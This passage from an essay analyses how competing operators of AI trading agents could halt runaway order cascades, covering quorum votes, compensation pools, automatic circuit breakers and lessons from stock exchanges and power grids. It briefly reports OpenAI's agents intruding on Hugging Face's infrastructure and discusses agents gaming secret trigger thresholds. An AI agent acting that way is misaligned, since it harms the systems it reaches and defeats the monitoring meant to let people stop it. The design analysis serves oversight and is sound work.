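Support for stopping together has been easier to get. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for some way to control the speed of automated AI development across borders. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities advance. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators.

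That is how firms in an assurance game would behave, because each would accept a slowdown that includes its rivals. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma might endorse the proposal too, since an endorsement is easy to give and to reverse. How the firms act at the first checkpoint that delays a profitable product would be better evidence. Perez adds that the proposals concern the pace of development and do not cover how to stop a system already in operation.

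Hugging Face stopped July's intrusion by OpenAI's agents without waiting for anyone. It was defending its own infrastructure, so it gained directly from acting and had no reason to leave it to a rival. An operator that suffers most of a cascade's early losses would be in a similar position.

### Stops within easy reach

Some of the clearest evidence comes from settings without competitors. An airliner's approach is *unstable* when, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. The rules then require the pilots to abandon the landing, climb and try again, which is called a *go-around*. Only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 project for the Flight Safety Foundation by Blajev and Curtis, cited by Perez.

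Pilots train for this manoeuvre and have full authority and a duty to perform it. Nobody else can do it for them, so their reluctance must have a cause other than free-riding. Airliners rarely crash on landing, so nearly all the pilots who continue an unstable approach must land safely, and each safe landing may make the rule seem less necessary. Staff at a reseller who ignore a series of warnings without harm could learn the same lesson. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

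Something similar happened when DigiCert revoked its faulty certificates days late, and when OpenAI's teams were slow to cut off an experiment in September that involved no rival. In all of these cases, the people in charge had the means and authority to stop. Compensation for lost trade would have changed little, because something other than a competitor was holding them back.

These cases are well known partly because the stop failed or came late. The most famous story of this kind, about the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, was misleading. Newspapers reported that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police, and the story inspired much of the research on bystanders. Kopányi-Peuker notes that later work found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

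Studies that count successes as well as failures give a fairer picture, but their results differ. The go-around rate is very low, and it covers all unstable approaches, including those that ended safely. Philpot and colleagues used security-camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten.

A fight is visible to everyone nearby and only one of them needs to intervene, whereas an unstable approach looks much like a normal one and only the two pilots can act. In its first minutes, a cascade would be more like the approach, since each reseller would see only some unusual orders. It might look more like the fight later, when prices are jumping and customers are complaining, but most of the money would be gone by then.

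People may also respond better once they know that a stop exists and that they are allowed to use it. After the fatal accident on the Somerville escalator in February, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and it was stopped within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. Two accidents aren't enough to show that the campaign made the difference, because the witnesses in July may have been more alert or the accident may have happened at a busier hour.

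Publicizing a stop button can also have drawbacks. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

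## How sure an operator must be, and how many must agree

A pool that repays most of the cost of halting makes operators more willing to send the signal, including when nothing is wrong. Without a pool, halting pays for an operator that is more than 20 per cent sure the cascade is real, but that earlier threshold assumed a halt costs 200,000 dollars either way. A mistaken halt usually costs more, because customers are quicker to blame a firm for an interruption that prevented nothing.

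### The operator's threshold and the group's

Let *p* be the probability, on the operator's evidence, that a cascade is under way, and let *f* be the extra cost of a false alarm. An operator that expects nobody else to act loses *p* × *D* on average by waiting. If it halts, it loses *c* for certain, plus *f* if there was no cascade. Halting is better when

p × D > c + (1 − p) × f, which gives p > (c + f) / (D + f).

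If *f* is 300,000 dollars, a reseller must be at least 38 per cent sure. A cascade costs the five resellers 5*D* together, so their joint threshold is (c + f) / (5D + f), or 9.4 per cent.

Between those two figures, a halt would benefit the group, but no single operator has reason to order one. At a probability of 25 per cent, a reseller loses 250,000 dollars on average by waiting and 425,000 by halting, so it waits. The five together lose 1,250,000 dollars on average, which is 825,000 more than the halt would have cost. The reseller may keep collecting evidence until it is 38 per cent sure, but if the cascade is real, each minute of delay costs the group another 500,000 dollars.

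The group's figure holds only if the other four lose nothing when they pause. The group's threshold rises to 13 per cent if pausing costs each of them 50,000 dollars, and to 25 per cent if it costs each 200,000, which is still well below the operator's. The operator's own threshold also rises if it thinks somebody else may act. If it thinks there is an even chance that a rival would stop a real cascade, it needs to be 62.5 per cent sure before pausing.

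A compensation pool could close the gap completely. If it repaid 80 per cent of the sender's costs from a halt, including the extra cost of a false alarm, each operator would bear a fifth of the cost and still avoid a fifth of the group's loss. Each operator's threshold would then be 9.4 per cent. This helps only if operators estimate *p* correctly, and the operator that sends the signal tends to be the one with the highest estimate.

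### When the most alarmed operator decides

Suppose 20 operators share a stop signal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless episode for a cascade. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if every member wants only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

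In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the action does as much harm as the size of a typical error (one standard deviation), a single agent would wrongly favour it 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

One remedy is for each agent to require stronger evidence when the group is larger. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. Each agent should judge its evidence as if all the others had considered the same question and decided not to act.

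The answer for the resellers depends on why the others are silent. Suppose one in a hundred strange trading episodes is a real cascade. Each reseller's monitoring raises an alarm in 60 per cent of real cascades and in 1 per cent of harmless episodes, independently of the others. The table shows what B should conclude after its own monitoring raises an alarm.

| What B knows about the other four | Chance that the cascade is real |
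|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| None of them has had an alarm | 1.6% |
| They have sent no signal, but would keep quiet about half of their alarms | 13% |
| Exactly one of them has also had an alarm | 71% |

In a group that shares one aim, silence means that the others looked and saw nothing, so B should not halt. Among competitors, silence may also mean that the others saw what B saw and are waiting for someone else to halt first. A halt would then be worthwhile for the group, since 13 per cent is above the group's threshold.

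*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone, and cites a concession on this point from Bostrom and colleagues, whose paper it criticizes. They suggest, though, that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group already biased against acting alone. The first-mover penalty creates that bias among competing operators. A marketplace that hasn't reduced the penalty therefore has more to fear from operators staying silent than from false alarms, while one with a generous compensation pool has reason to require more than one vote to trigger a stop.

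### Requiring more than one vote

A *quorum* is the number of operators that must agree before the signal takes effect. With five resellers whose monitoring works as described above, and who all vote as soon as they have an alarm, the results are:

| Votes needed | Real cascades stopped | Harmless episodes stopped | Best for the group when real cascades are |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 4.9% | more than about 6% of episodes |
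| Two | 91% | 0.1% | between 0.04% and 6% |
| Three | 68% | about 0.001% | fewer than 0.04% |

The last column weighs the $4.8 million that the group saves by stopping a real cascade against the $500,000 that a false alarm costs the sender. Requiring two votes instead of one misses another 8 per cent of real cascades but removes nearly all the false alarms. Requiring three misses a further 23 per cent and removes very few false alarms, because few remain. Two is therefore the best choice over a wide range of assumptions.

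These figures depend on the operators making independent mistakes, but different language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model available would therefore not make the five firms' mistakes independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

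A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

Exam questions and forecasts are very different from monitoring trades, and some operators will use simple rules instead of language models. But the resellers also watch the same prices on the same marketplace, so one faulty price feed could alarm all five. The next table shows the effect of two departures from the ideal. In the middle columns, the five monitoring systems act as one system half the time and independently the other half. In the last column, mistakes are independent but each operator reports only half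 of its alarms.

| Votes needed | Shared errors: real cascades stopped | Shared errors: harmless episodes stopped | Withheld votes: real cascades stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 3.0% | 83% |
| Two | 76% | 0.55% | 47% |
| Three | 64% | 0.50% | 16% |

When operators share errors, requiring a third vote hardly reduces false alarms, because the operators that agree are often repeating the same mistake. A better rule would require votes based on different kinds of evidence, such as a rejected invoice at one firm and a sudden shortage of stock at another.

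Withheld votes do the most harm when the quorum is high. An operator might hold back because it fears blame, or because it expects enough others to vote without it. The marketplace can reduce the fear of blame by keeping votes secret. It can also count an operator's failure to answer a direct question in time as a vote to stop, though this would produce more false alarms at night, when fewer staff are on duty.

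Collecting votes also takes time. If the second vote arrives a minute after the first, a real cascade costs the group another 500,000 dollars, as much as a false alarm costs the sender.

The quorum should grow with the number of operators, but slowly. With 20 operators and independent errors, a quorum of two would stop 1.7 per cent of harmless episodes and a quorum of three would stop 0.1 per cent, the same rate as a quorum of two among five operators. A quorum of three among 20 would still detect almost every real cascade. A majority rule would need 11 votes, which operators would seldom reach if they often held back.

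### Warnings, slowdowns and stops that lapse

A marketplace can also offer steps that cost less than a halt, so that operators can take them on weaker evidence.

The mildest signal is a warning, which asks operators to report what they see but doesn't require anyone to pause. If B learns that a second reseller also has an alarm, the chance of a real cascade rises from 38 per cent to 71 per cent, and if the second reseller has none, it falls to 1.6 per cent. Passenger alarms on current trains already work as warnings. Perez explains that an alarm set off between stations sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Similarly, California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the operator in charge of the unit can order one.

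Warnings fail when nobody responds. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no reaction, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A marketplace should therefore acknowledge each warning at once and require the other operators to answer within a fixed time. It must also discourage misuse, since one British train company recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in a year.

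A slowdown limits how many orders agents can place, or holds each order for a set time before it becomes final. It resembles the "glide stop" that Perez describes on escalators, which stops the steps gently in non-emergencies so that riders don't fall. Its main benefit is giving people time to act. If the marketplace cuts all trading to a quarter of its normal speed in a real cascade, each reseller loses 125,000 dollars instead of 500,000 during the five minutes staff need before they can act. The slowdown does little about free-riding, because in the war of attrition each reseller loses about 160,000 dollars on average before anyone halts, however fast the losses arrive. The marketplace should impose the slowdown on everyone, since a reseller that slows down alone will lose orders to faster rivals.

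The third option is a short stop that a few operators can start but that ends unless more of them confirm it. ZKsync, a group of linked blockchains, uses one. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, three of the eight members of its security council can freeze the system for 12 hours in response to a security threat. Freezing it for seven days takes six members, and so does lifting a freeze early. Once the council has used both kinds of freeze, it can't start another until an emergency upgrade passes, which two other bodies must also approve. This prevents a small group from keeping the system closed by renewing short freezes. Either kind of freeze pauses the shared bridge, which links the chains, and every chain connected to it, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm with a seat on the council.

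ZKsync's token holders voted in April 2026 to reduce the council from 12 members to eight. The proposal, by the ZKsync Security Council (2026), scaled most quorums down in proportion but still required three members for a short freeze, on the view that a minimum number should take part whatever the council's size. This example is more useful for choosing voting rules than for judging speed or incentives. Council members have up to six hours to respond, which is far too long for a ten-minute cascade. They are firms paid 3,000 dollars a month, and most probably lose few customers by voting to freeze.

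The resellers' first stage could be a two-minute pause that any one of them can start. Suppose a pause that lapses costs its sender 50,000 dollars and a confirmed one costs the usual 200,000. If each of the other four confirms whenever it has an alarm of its own, at least one will confirm in 97 per cent of real cascades. An operator then needs to be only 6 per cent sure that a cascade is real for starting the pause to be worthwhile, compared with 38 per cent for a full halt. Even if the others withhold half of their votes, that threshold stays below 8 per cent. The weakness is that a real cascade resumes after two minutes if nobody confirms the pause.

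### Fitting the method to the game

A stop that lapses suits the volunteer's dilemma, where one halt is enough and the main danger is that nobody halts. One operator can act quickly on weak evidence, and the others then decide whether it was right to stop.

In an assurance game, where the cascade ends only if all five stop, the curse works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a plan needs everyone, a single doubter can spoil it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If each reseller has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real cascade and must do so on its own, all five will recognise it in only 0.6^5, or 8 per cent, of cases. A warning helps because an operator that would halt if the others did can learn that they are alarmed too. A binding quorum helps more. If the marketplace pauses all five accounts after two votes, it stops 91 per cent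 of real cascades.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a warning achieves nothing, because an operator would keep trading even if it were certain of the cascade. The same operator may still vote for a stop that binds everyone. In the earlier example of this game, each reseller loses 700,000 dollars if all five halt and 1,000,000 if none does. A joint stop costs each reseller 200,000 dollars and saves it 500,000 if the cascade is real, so it should vote for one once it is 40 per cent sure of the cascade, ignoring the extra cost of a false alarm.

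None of these votes would arrive in time to stop a six-second cascade. The marketplace could slow such a cascade enough for people to vote on it, but only if software applies the slowdown without waiting for them.

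## Building a trigger that halts automatically

Software can impose a full pause as well as a slowdown. If the marketplace pauses all five resellers at once whenever a measured quantity crosses a threshold they agreed on in advance, most of the penalty for stopping first disappears, because no rival on the marketplace is open to take the others' customers. Since no reseller sends the signal, a customer angry about a false alarm can't blame one for sending it, and no reseller can wait for another to send it.

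The resellers still bear the cost of the pause and lose any trade that moves to direct contracts or another platform. Someone also has to choose the threshold and will be blamed if it is a bad one. But the five can argue about the threshold while trading is calm and none of them knows whose mistake will start the next cascade.

An automatic trigger can make voluntary halts rarer. A reseller that expects the trigger to act within 30 seconds is unlikely to spend 200,000 dollars to halt sooner. The loss is small if the reseller knows when to stop relying on the trigger, because it can then decide for itself whether to halt.

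### What to measure, and against what

The trigger should measure something that changes early in a cascade. In the resellers' chain, prices rise only after C and D run short, but the number of orders that resellers place with one another rises as soon as B's agent starts buying to fill A's order. The count should exclude outside customers' orders, because a busy sales day could otherwise stop the market. It should include cancellations, because they spread the fault in the second half of the chain.

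The marketplace must then decide what counts as normal. If it compares orders with the last few minutes, it catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow build-up, because the reference rises along with the orders. A fixed reference, such as yesterday's average, catches the slow build-up but may also react to ordinary growth. US share trading uses one rule of each kind.

### Price bands and market-wide halts in US share trading

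The US rule for single shares, called *limit up-limit down*, dates from 2012 and covers every exchange, so a share can't simply go on trading elsewhere as it could in May 2010. Two central data processors, which collect prices from all the exchanges, average each share's trades over the previous five minutes and set a band around that reference price. The widths appear in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026):

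| Previous closing price | Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and selected funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 dollars | 5% | 10% |
| 0.75 to 3 dollars | 20% | 20% |
| Below 0.75 dollars | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

The widths double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for shares in the last column priced above 3 dollars.

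A large company's share with a reference price of 25 dollars has a band from 23.75 to 26.25 dollars, and no trade may take place outside it. If the lowest offer to sell falls to 23.75, the share enters a *limit state* for 15 seconds. If buyers accept those offers or the sellers withdraw them in that time, normal trading resumes. Otherwise trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes, and the exchange may extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan. The same happens in reverse if the highest bid rises to 26.25.

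In 2025 shares entered a limit state 97,195 times. About 11 per cent of these cases led to a pause, and the short first stage avoided a pause in the rest. Pauses rose from 8,787 in 2024 to 10,763, an average of 43 per trading day. The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, saw no need to change the bands. It is preparing bands for overnight trading, which has none. Agents that trade around the clock would need such protection at all hours from the start.

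Because the reference price moves with the share price, a steady fall can avoid a pause. If the 25-dollar share fell by 1 per cent a minute, it would stay within about 3.5 per cent of its recent average, so it could lose 45 per cent in an hour without triggering one.

The second rule covers that gap for the whole market. It halts all trading in shares and share options when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) stops it for the rest of the day. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. Exchanges previously used the Dow Jones index and wider thresholds. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the US stock exchange IEX,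 says that the S&P 500 had become the better measure of the broad market and the better basis for coordinating halts in shares and futures.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) gives the times of four Level 1 halts in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date | Halt began | Index at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
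| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

Trading firm Optiver's guide *5 things you should know about* market-wide breakers lists no other Level 1 halt and no halt at Level 2 or 3. An older version of the breakers, based on the Dow Jones, stopped trading in October 1997.

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Its members run exchanges and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms, so they were judging a system they use and partly run. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had set off the halt, but this doesn't mean the halts failed, because they were meant to give people time and the news was bad.

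On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had completed their opening auctions. The Working Group still advised against a grace period at the start of the day. An agent marketplace that closes overnight would also have to decide whether to have a grace period, since orders would pile up before it opened.

The halts also exposed a mismatch between the thresholds for futures and shares. S&P 500 futures had a 5 per cent overnight limit and reached it before each of the three morning halts, so traders lost an important guide to prices while shares could still fall further. The futures exchange has since widened its limit to 7 per cent. During a 15-minute share halt, it now reopens futures after ten minutes so that share traders have a price to go by. If the resellers also trade on a second platform, the two platforms should also agree on their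 thresholds.

### How a power grid shares out the cuts

A power grid runs at one frequency, 60 hertz in North America. The frequency falls across the whole grid when power stations supply less than customers use. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. *Under-frequency load shedding* is an automatic trigger that prevents this. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it drops to preset levels, without an order from a control room.

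In a three-step design, the relays might cut 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, another 10 per cent at 58.9 and a final 10 per cent at 58.5. Suppose the grid suddenly loses 8 per cent of its supply and has no reserves. The first step leaves a shortage of 3 per cent, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. The second step brings the total cut to 15 per cent, which is 7 per cent too much. Generators must then reduce their output before the frequency climbs too high. Smaller steps would overshoot less but take longer to cover a large shortage.

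Utilities share the cuts in proportion to their demand because a shortage can begin anywhere and a collapse would hurt them all. A utility that fitted fewer relays would be free-riding, keeping its own customers connected while relying on its neighbours' cuts. Concentrating the cuts in one area would also change the flow of power between areas and could overload the lines.

The marketplace can copy the proportional rule in a slowdown by reducing each reseller's permitted order rate by the same percentage. The relays are harder to copy because every utility can read the grid's frequency for itself, but only the marketplace can count all the orders between resellers, so the resellers have to trust its count. A separate organisation could run a second count from the same data. The Working Group similarly recommended an independent calculation of the S&P 500 so that the trigger would not depend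 on one source.

### What pauses do to a market

*Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compares 934 automatic trading interruptions in Spain with the German ones described earlier, from the same years. The German interruptions last about two minutes, and Deutsche Börse keeps their thresholds secret. The Spanish ones last about five minutes, and the Madrid exchange publishes their thresholds.

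In the 15 minutes after an interruption, prices varied 23 per cent less than in the 15 minutes before it in Germany and 20 per cent less in Spain. Trading also became more expensive, as the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 6 per cent in Germany and 12 per cent in Spain. The volume of orders close to the current price fell by 10 and 19 per cent respectively. Part of this drop in volatility would probably have happened anyway, since an interruption begins when prices are unusually volatile. This paper too lacks a comparison group.

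Shorter pauses and narrower thresholds were associated with larger falls in volatility. The evidence for short pauses is weak because nearly all the variation in length is between Frankfurt and Madrid, which may differ in other ways that the analysis doesn't capture. The evidence on thresholds is stronger because they also varied within each exchange. But narrow thresholds cause more unnecessary interruptions, according to the paper.

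Interruptions calmed prices less on days when they hit many shares, so a marketplace shouldn't expect a pause alone to settle a broad cascade. The resellers' staff would need to use the pause to find the faulty order.

### The rush before the threshold

A known threshold can make a halt more likely. Traders who fear being trapped by a halt may trade early, and their orders push the price towards the threshold. Clapham and colleagues trace this *magnet effect* to several earlier papers, including Subrahmanyam's of 1994. A trigger based on order counts would be at least as vulnerable, because every order placed to get ahead of the halt raises the count.

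Two policy reversals support the objection. In January 2016, China's new market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading twice in its first four days, and the authorities removed it. US money market funds hold short-term debt and normally let investors withdraw at any time, but they used to have *redemption gates*, which let them suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets ran low. Investors who saw a fund approaching that point had good reason to get out first, and each withdrawal brought the gate closer. The SEC removed the gates in 2023.

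Trades rise sharply just before an interruption in both the German and Spanish data. Traders may be rushing to trade before the halt, or a burst of news may have moved the price and set off the interruption. Only Madrid publishes its thresholds, but traders can estimate the German ones, so comparing the two exchanges doesn't show whether publication matters.

The more a trader stands to lose by being trapped, the stronger its urge to rush. A reseller that earns 30,000 dollars an hour can lose at most 2,500 dollars of ordinary profit in a five-minute pause, which hardly justifies a panic purchase, but it could lose 240,000 in an eight-hour closure. The redemption gate was like the long closure, because an investor who needed cash might have had to wait for days. The resellers' staff also need five minutes before they can act, so that is a sensible first length for the marketplace's pause,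 with one extension if orders still look abnormal at the end.

The US rules reduce the rush in two other ways. In a limit state, traders can still trade at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so a rush can't push the price further. And because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day, the next threshold after reopening is six percentage points lower. A second threshold just below the first would give traders a reason to hurry as soon as trading resumed.

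### Proposals for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a future in which many limited agents trade skills and services and together become as capable as a single general intelligence. It proposes that such agents trade in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers. These could be triggered by a rapid rise in transactions between agents, an unusual concentration of resources in one group of agents, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.

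The response would escalate in tiers. The market would first raise transaction costs or limit the speed of particular agents or parts of the market, and in the most serious case it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would also alert people so they could analyse the cause. The paper gives no threshold values and reports no test of the breakers.

Reid and colleagues propose similar tiers for two different failures. In the first, agents use up a shared resource, such as an allowance of computing services, and the breaker responds to their combined use. In the second, many agents react to the same signal at once. If one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, for example, thousands of customers' agents may switch to it, then leave together when it raises the price. Here the breaker would measure how closely the agents' actions match. A resellers' marketplace could use that measure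 too, since five agents buying the same server model in the same second would be a warning even if total volume were modest. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market.

### Whether to publish the threshold

Reid and colleagues say the trigger conditions for breakers on shared resources "must be opaque to participants" so that agents don't game them. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise withhold details of a market's monitoring from all the agents in it. Stock exchanges mostly publish their trigger conditions. In *Circuit Breakers*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed 44 trading venues in 2016 and found that 38 had breakers. Ninety-two per cent of those that answered the question about disclosure published everything about their thresholds. Three exchanges withheld details such as the width of the price range so that traders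 wouldn't set off a halt on purpose.

Secret thresholds may not stay secret. To study the German interruptions, the researchers estimated the hidden thresholds from trading records. They tested the method on the Spanish exchange, where the thresholds are public, and their estimates came within a quarter of a percentage point in more than 81 per cent of cases. An agent with a long trading history could do the same, but a newcomer with little data could not. Clapham and colleagues make a related argument for publishing thresholds, because professional traders can work them out and small investors can't. They found no significant effect of disclosure on volatility or on the cost of trading, but that finding again rests on comparing one German exchange with one Spanish one.

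Whether gaming the trigger does harm depends on what the trigger measures. If resellers' agents slow their orders to stay under a limit on the total order rate, the limit has worked. If the trigger instead looks for many small orders that arrive together, an agent could avoid it by buying the same amount in a few large orders, and the danger would remain. Keeping the trigger's rule secret is more useful in the second case. Secrecy does little against a reseller that wants a pause because it has fallen behind on deliveries, since it can keep placing orders until trading stops. Limiting how much any one participant can add to the count would be a better defence against this.

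Operators also need to know some of the rules in advance, so that their agents recognise a pause and leave their orders in place, and their staff know how long it will last. The marketplace can publish the quantity it measures, the tiers, the length of each pause and a range for the threshold, then draw the exact threshold at random each day. An outside auditor could keep the daily figures so that resellers can later check that the marketplace followed its own rule. A random threshold also weakens the rush to place orders before a pause, because no agent knows how many more orders will trigger one.

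### A threshold for the resellers' marketplace

Suppose the resellers' agents normally send one another 600 orders, changes and cancellations a minute. The marketplace counts them over the last ten seconds and pauses everyone for five minutes when the rate reaches some multiple of normal. The figures below are invented, but a marketplace could estimate its own by replaying past trading and simulated cascades.

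Assume two cascades a year. In each, the order rate climbs by one multiple of normal every ten seconds, so it reaches twice normal after ten seconds and four times normal after thirty. The five resellers together lose about 83,000 dollars in every ten seconds. Some cascades never reach the higher multiples. One that the trigger misses costs the five about 3.5 million dollars, made up of 2.5 million while staff get ready to act and 1 million while the firms wait for one another. The last three columns give the total yearly cost to the five, in millions of dollars, for three possible costs of a pause:

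| Pause when orders reach | False halts a year | Cascades caught | A pause costs 50,000 | A pause costs 250,000 | A pause costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 100 | 95% | 5.6 | 26.0 | 102.4 |
| 3 times | 20 | 90% | 2.1 | 6.5 | 22.8 |
| 4 times | 6 | 80% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| 6 times | 1 | 60% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 30% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| No trigger | 0 | 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

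The lowest pause cost, 10,000 dollars for each reseller, fits a short pause that only delays orders. The highest, 200,000 dollars each, is the full original penalty and would apply only if customers left for another platform. The best threshold rises from three times normal to four when a pause costs the group about 56,000 dollars, and to six at about 278,000. In these first two columns, the two best thresholds cost nearly the same, so drawing the daily threshold at random between them would add little cost.

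The result depends heavily on how often cascades happen. If they came once in ten years and a pause cost 250,000 dollars, having no trigger would cost the five about 350,000 dollars a year, while a trigger at four times normal would cost 1.6 million, nearly all of it from false halts. Only a trigger at about ten times normal would still save money, and only slightly. A new marketplace won't know the true frequency, so it could start with a high threshold for pauses and rely on cheaper measures below it.

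Suppose one such measure is a slowdown: the marketplace cuts trading to a quarter of its speed when activity reaches twice the normal rate, at a cost of 5,000 dollars each time, and pauses everyone at four times the normal rate. The slowdown would start about 102 times a year, costing 510,000 dollars and saving about 740,000, mostly in cascades that never become fast enough to cause a pause. The marketplace must count the orders that agents try to place, because a slowdown reduces the number that go through, and counting only those could keep the total below the threshold for a pause indefinitely.

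None of these settings would stop a cascade that finishes in six seconds. It moves a hundred times faster, so the marketplace would have to count messages over a tenth of a second, when normal trading produces one on average. Four or more would arrive by chance in about 1.9 per cent of these intervals, causing about 680 false halts an hour. The compulsory delay that Reid and colleagues suggest would work better. If the marketplace held every order between resellers for ten seconds, the fault would need at least thirty seconds to travel from A to B, then to C and D, and on to E.

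## Whether to make halting compulsory, and for whom

A marketplace's pause doesn't stop orders placed under direct contracts or on other platforms, so the fault can continue there unless a rule requires the agents placing those orders to pause too.

Such a rule could require operators to halt when someone sends the signal, or to send it themselves when they suspect a cascade. The first duty is easy to check, because logs record when the message arrived and when the agents stopped. The second is much harder to enforce, because proving a breach means proving what the operator's staff knew at the time.

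### Four arrangements on the same points

A designer can choose between voluntary use, a contractual duty among the marketplace's members, a legal duty, and a halt that someone else orders. The table splits the last option in two because a marketplace can act much faster than a public authority. In the table, the contractual and legal duties are duties to honour a stop signal.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost to the first to halt | False alarms | Who is left out |
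|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use | Staff need minutes, then wait for a rival to go first | The full penalty | Few, because the sender pays for them | Anyone who prefers to keep trading |
| Contractual duty | As above until someone sends the signal, then seconds | Lower, because rivals must pause at once | Each one stops every member | Firms that haven't signed |
| Legal duty | The same as a contract | Lower still if the law also bars claims | Each one stops every firm covered | Firms abroad or below a size limit |
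| Marketplace's order | Seconds with an automatic trigger | Nobody halts first | Depends on the threshold | Trade on other platforms |
| Public authority's order | Hours or days | Nobody halts first | Probably rare, but very disruptive | Firms outside its jurisdiction |

Voluntary use has a fair chance of working in the volunteer's dilemma, where one halt is enough. It can also work in an assurance game, where all five firms must stop, but only if they trust one another. Given the figures in the earlier table for that game, a reseller should halt if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other four will all halt. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 67 per cent sure of each one.

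A contract can replace that trust. Suppose each member leaves a deposit with the marketplace and loses it if its agents keep trading after the signal. Once the deposit exceeds 200,000 dollars, a reseller does better by halting even if it is sure another will keep trading. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit above 100,000 dollars is enough, because a reseller gains only that much by trading on. If the marketplace catches only half of all breaches, it must double either deposit.

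Neither duty determines who sends the stop signal. Once all five operators must honour it, one message stops them all, so the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma both become a volunteer's dilemma, in which each operator waits for another to send the signal. An order from the marketplace solves all three games if the marketplace can see the cascade and loses enough from it to act.

Resellers might be more willing to send the signal if the marketplace fined any reseller that had an alarm during a real cascade and told nobody. Without a fine, a reseller that expects nobody else to act must be 38 per cent sure that a cascade is real before it halts. A fine of 1,000,000 dollars lowers this threshold to 22 per cent. A fine of 4,000,000 dollars, which equals the other four resellers' losses, lowers it to 9.4 per cent, the best threshold for the group. A fine of 10,000,000 dollars would lower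 it to 4.4 per cent, so resellers would halt even when about 22 alarms are false for every real one.

The fine also gives operators a reason to switch off their monitoring, since a reseller that never had an alarm has nothing to report. A marketplace that fines operators for not reporting would therefore have to require monitoring as well, and check its quality. Compensating the sender avoids this problem.

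Two examples from Perez show the strengths and weaknesses of arrangements at opposite ends of the table. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers joined forces to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order bound every American airline that flew the aircraft, so no airline had to ground its own planes while a competitor kept flying the same model. But the order came only after two fatal crashes. Even Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its models in June 2026, which was quick for a government intervention, gave the company 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, whereas the resellers' cascade lasts ten minutes.

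### How New York and Chicago came to stop together

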